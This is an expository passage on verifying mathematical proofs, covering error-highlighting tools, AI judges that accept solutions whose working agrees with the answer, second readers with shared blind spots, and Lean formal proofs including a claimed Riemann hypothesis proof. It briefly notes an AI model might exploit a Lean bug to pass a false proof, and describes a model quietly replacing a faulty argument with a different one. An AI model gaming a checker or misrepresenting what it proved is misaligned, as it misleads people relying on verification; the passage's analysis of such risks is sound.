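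Reading selectively saves time, but it can also make a reader less accurate. Suppose someone working without the tool catches 70% of errors. The tool marks 80% of errors, and a mark raises the reader's chance of recognizing an error to 80%. If the reader checks the unmarked steps as carefully as before, they catch 78% of all errors:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.78

If checkers stop checking unmarked steps, they catch only 64% of the errors, fewer than without the tool. Chen and colleagues did not measure how carefully people read the unmarked steps. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, readers spent less time on solutions with highlighted facts and caught fewer errors. This is indirect evidence of the risk, because the highlights marked important information rather than suspected mistakes, and readers may respond differently to warnings.

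Omissions are a further problem for this kind of tool, which can at best mark a conclusion that depends on the missing case.

### AI judges that follow the answer

An AI model can also judge the whole derivation and accept or reject it. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice errors in the working. They took 720 AI solutions with correct answers to competition and school exam problems in English, Turkish and Portuguese, and made altered copies of each. Three AI judges assessed every version three times, and the majority verdict counted.

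| Version of the solution | Accepted by DeepSeek V4-Flash | Accepted by Qwen3.6 | Accepted by R1-distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 93% | 98% | 90% |
| One number changed in the middle | 93% | 98% | 92% |
| Only the final answer changed | 18% | 34% | 71% |
| Same wrong answer used throughout | 25% | 54% | 62% |

Changing a number in the middle of a solution had no measurable effect on any judge. V4-Flash rejected 7% of these solutions and 7% of the unaltered ones, a balanced accuracy of 50%, which is chance. Deleting the last quarter of the working but keeping the right answer lowered acceptance by only 3 to 8 percentage points.

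V4-Flash and Qwen3.6 usually rejected a solution when only its final answer was wrong. They accepted more solutions when the wrong value also replaced the right one throughout the working, even though these solutions contained more errors. Their verdicts seem to have depended mostly on whether the working agreed with the final answer. R1-distill didn't show this pattern and accepted most wrong answers in both cases.

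The test may make the judges look worse at checking mathematics than they are. A program made the changes, and nobody checked by hand whether later steps used the altered number. If everything after a wrong number is right, a judge might reasonably treat it as a typo. All three judges were open-weight models, not the strongest available. But Taşaltı and colleagues cite a study by Sun and colleagues in which leading models rated as flawless up to half of a set of solutions that had right answers but invalid reasoning.

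A correct final answer can lead both people and AI judges to trust faulty steps. If an AI judge and the reader both approve a solution for this reason, the judge's approval adds almost no evidence that the steps are correct.

### A second independent reader

A second reader helps more when the two readers miss different errors. Suppose each reader misses 30% of flawed derivations, and a derivation passes only if both approve it. If their mistakes are independent, 9% of flawed derivations (0.3 × 0.3) pass both readers, so adding the second reader raises the detection rate from 70% to 91%.

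Now suppose that the readers share blind spots, so that neither can recognize the error in a share b of flawed derivations. Each still misses 30% overall, so each misses a share (0.3 − b)/(1 − b) of the rest. If they miss those independently, the share that both miss is

b + (0.3 − b)² / (1 − b)

The table also shows the chance that an approved derivation is flawed, assuming that one derivation in five is flawed and that each reader independently rejects 10% of sound ones.

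| Flawed derivations neither reader can recognize | Flawed derivations both miss | Chance of an error after both approve |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 14% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 21% | 6.2% |
| 30% | 30% | 8.5% |

With one reader, the chance that an approved derivation is flawed is 7.7%. If two readers miss exactly the same errors, adding the second makes an approved derivation slightly more likely to be flawed, because the second reader only causes more sound derivations to be rejected. Out of 80 sound derivations, the two readers together reject about 15, compared with 8 for one reader. Requiring both readers to object before a derivation is rejected would cut false alarms to 1%, but even fully independent readers would then catch only 49% of flawed derivations.

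Panko's spreadsheet experiment gives a rough idea of how large the overlap can be. Individuals missed 37% of the errors and groups of three missed 17%. The same model would produce this result if nobody in the group could recognize about 16% of the errors. The groups also worked together, so they may have missed some errors because people deferred to one another.

The same calculation applies if the second reader is an AI model. Its overall accuracy matters less than whether it catches the errors that the person misses. If the person reaches a verdict before seeing the AI's comments, their mistakes are also more likely to be independent of the AI's than if they use the comments to decide where to look.

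### What a formal proof removes

A program checks every step of a formal proof against the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic, so nobody has to read the steps to know that the theorem is true, as Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. The program also rejects correct arguments that leave something out, so a failed attempt to formalize a proof doesn't show that the proof is wrong.

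Writing formal proofs used to require specialist skills. Taylor (2026) says in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians formalize their own papers, and gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how much reading this can save. The hypothesis is that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, have real part 1/2. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI model Claude. It was about 17 million lines of Lean code, with no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports Alpöge's explanation that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten minutes a page, one person would need about 20 years of full-time work to read them.

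Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. The volunteers who checked it used four criteria from Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog about formal proof:

- The formal statement says what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement came from Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
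- The code compiles. Dozens of people confirmed this.
- The code proves that exact statement, and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them.
- The proof is valid. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of these programs, nanoda, took less than half an hour.

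Using several programs matters because Lean has had a bug that could let it accept a false proof, and an AI model might exploit such a bug. Programs written separately are unlikely to share a bug. But none of them could have caught a misstatement like the one in the Erdős problem described earlier, so a person still has to judge the first criterion.

That judgment can depend on a small detail. The zeta function has "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which don't have real part 1/2. A formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis that didn't exclude them would be false, and one that excluded too many other zeros could be true but much easier to prove.

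On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of the proof that has about 76,000 lines and proves exactly the same theorems. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six checking programs accepted it in a five-hour run. The new version is less than 1/200 as long as the original, which makes the proof easier to study, but the theorem had already passed the same kinds of check.

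AI models can quickly find problems in a proof, but a proof in which they find none may still be wrong. Torres reports that Alessandro Masullo's 940-page human-written draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Within hours, readers using AI models reported problems in Masullo's draft.

Some mathematicians also want more than formal verification. Benjamin Friedman writes in Proofs and Prompts that he believes results verified in Lean, but basically as an appeal to authority. He says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

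### When the written proof and the formal proof differ

A paper that comes with Lean code may still contain claims that no program has checked. Buzzard estimates, in a post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper contains a claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper.

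Even when the formal theorem is the right one, its proof can differ from the written argument. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with a short example. The theorem says that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. Their deliberately faulty proof factors the expression as

(x − 1)(x + 1)²

and says that both factors are nonnegative. The factorization is wrong, as a reader can see by trying x = 0, which gives −1 instead of 1. The correct factorization is

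(x − 1)²(x + 1)

which is indeed never negative for these values of x. The researchers asked ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra, to write the faulty argument as a Lean proof. It used the correct factorization instead, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who was told only that the proof had been checked in Lean might then trust the faulty written version.

Lean code can prove a theorem by a different argument from the original because an AI model usually keeps revising the code until Lean accepts it. Lean checks whether the code proves the theorem, not whether it follows the original argument. If the original argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by finding a different one.

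Bastounis and colleagues also found two mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The paper controls m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem is weaker because it needs m + 5. For a pressure term, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method.

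These mismatches matter to someone who wants to use the paper's intermediate results. A mathematician who relied on the stronger m + 4 estimate, for example, would still have to check its written proof. The mismatches don't cast doubt on the formally proved theorem, and the researchers do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

AI can help find such mismatches. When the researchers asked GPT-6 Astra about the two passages, it described the differences in about three minutes for each passage, but confirming them by hand was slow. They also argue that no program can resolve every ambiguity in written mathematics, but this limit applies to the set of all possible texts and doesn't prevent a person from comparing a particular lemma with its Lean version.

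The Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, has a complete formal proof but no complete written one. Rubinstein has used several AI models to write a readable account, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November. The draft reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other statements but doesn't prove any of them outright. A reader could correctly approve every step in the draft and still have to rely on Lean for the rest of the proof.
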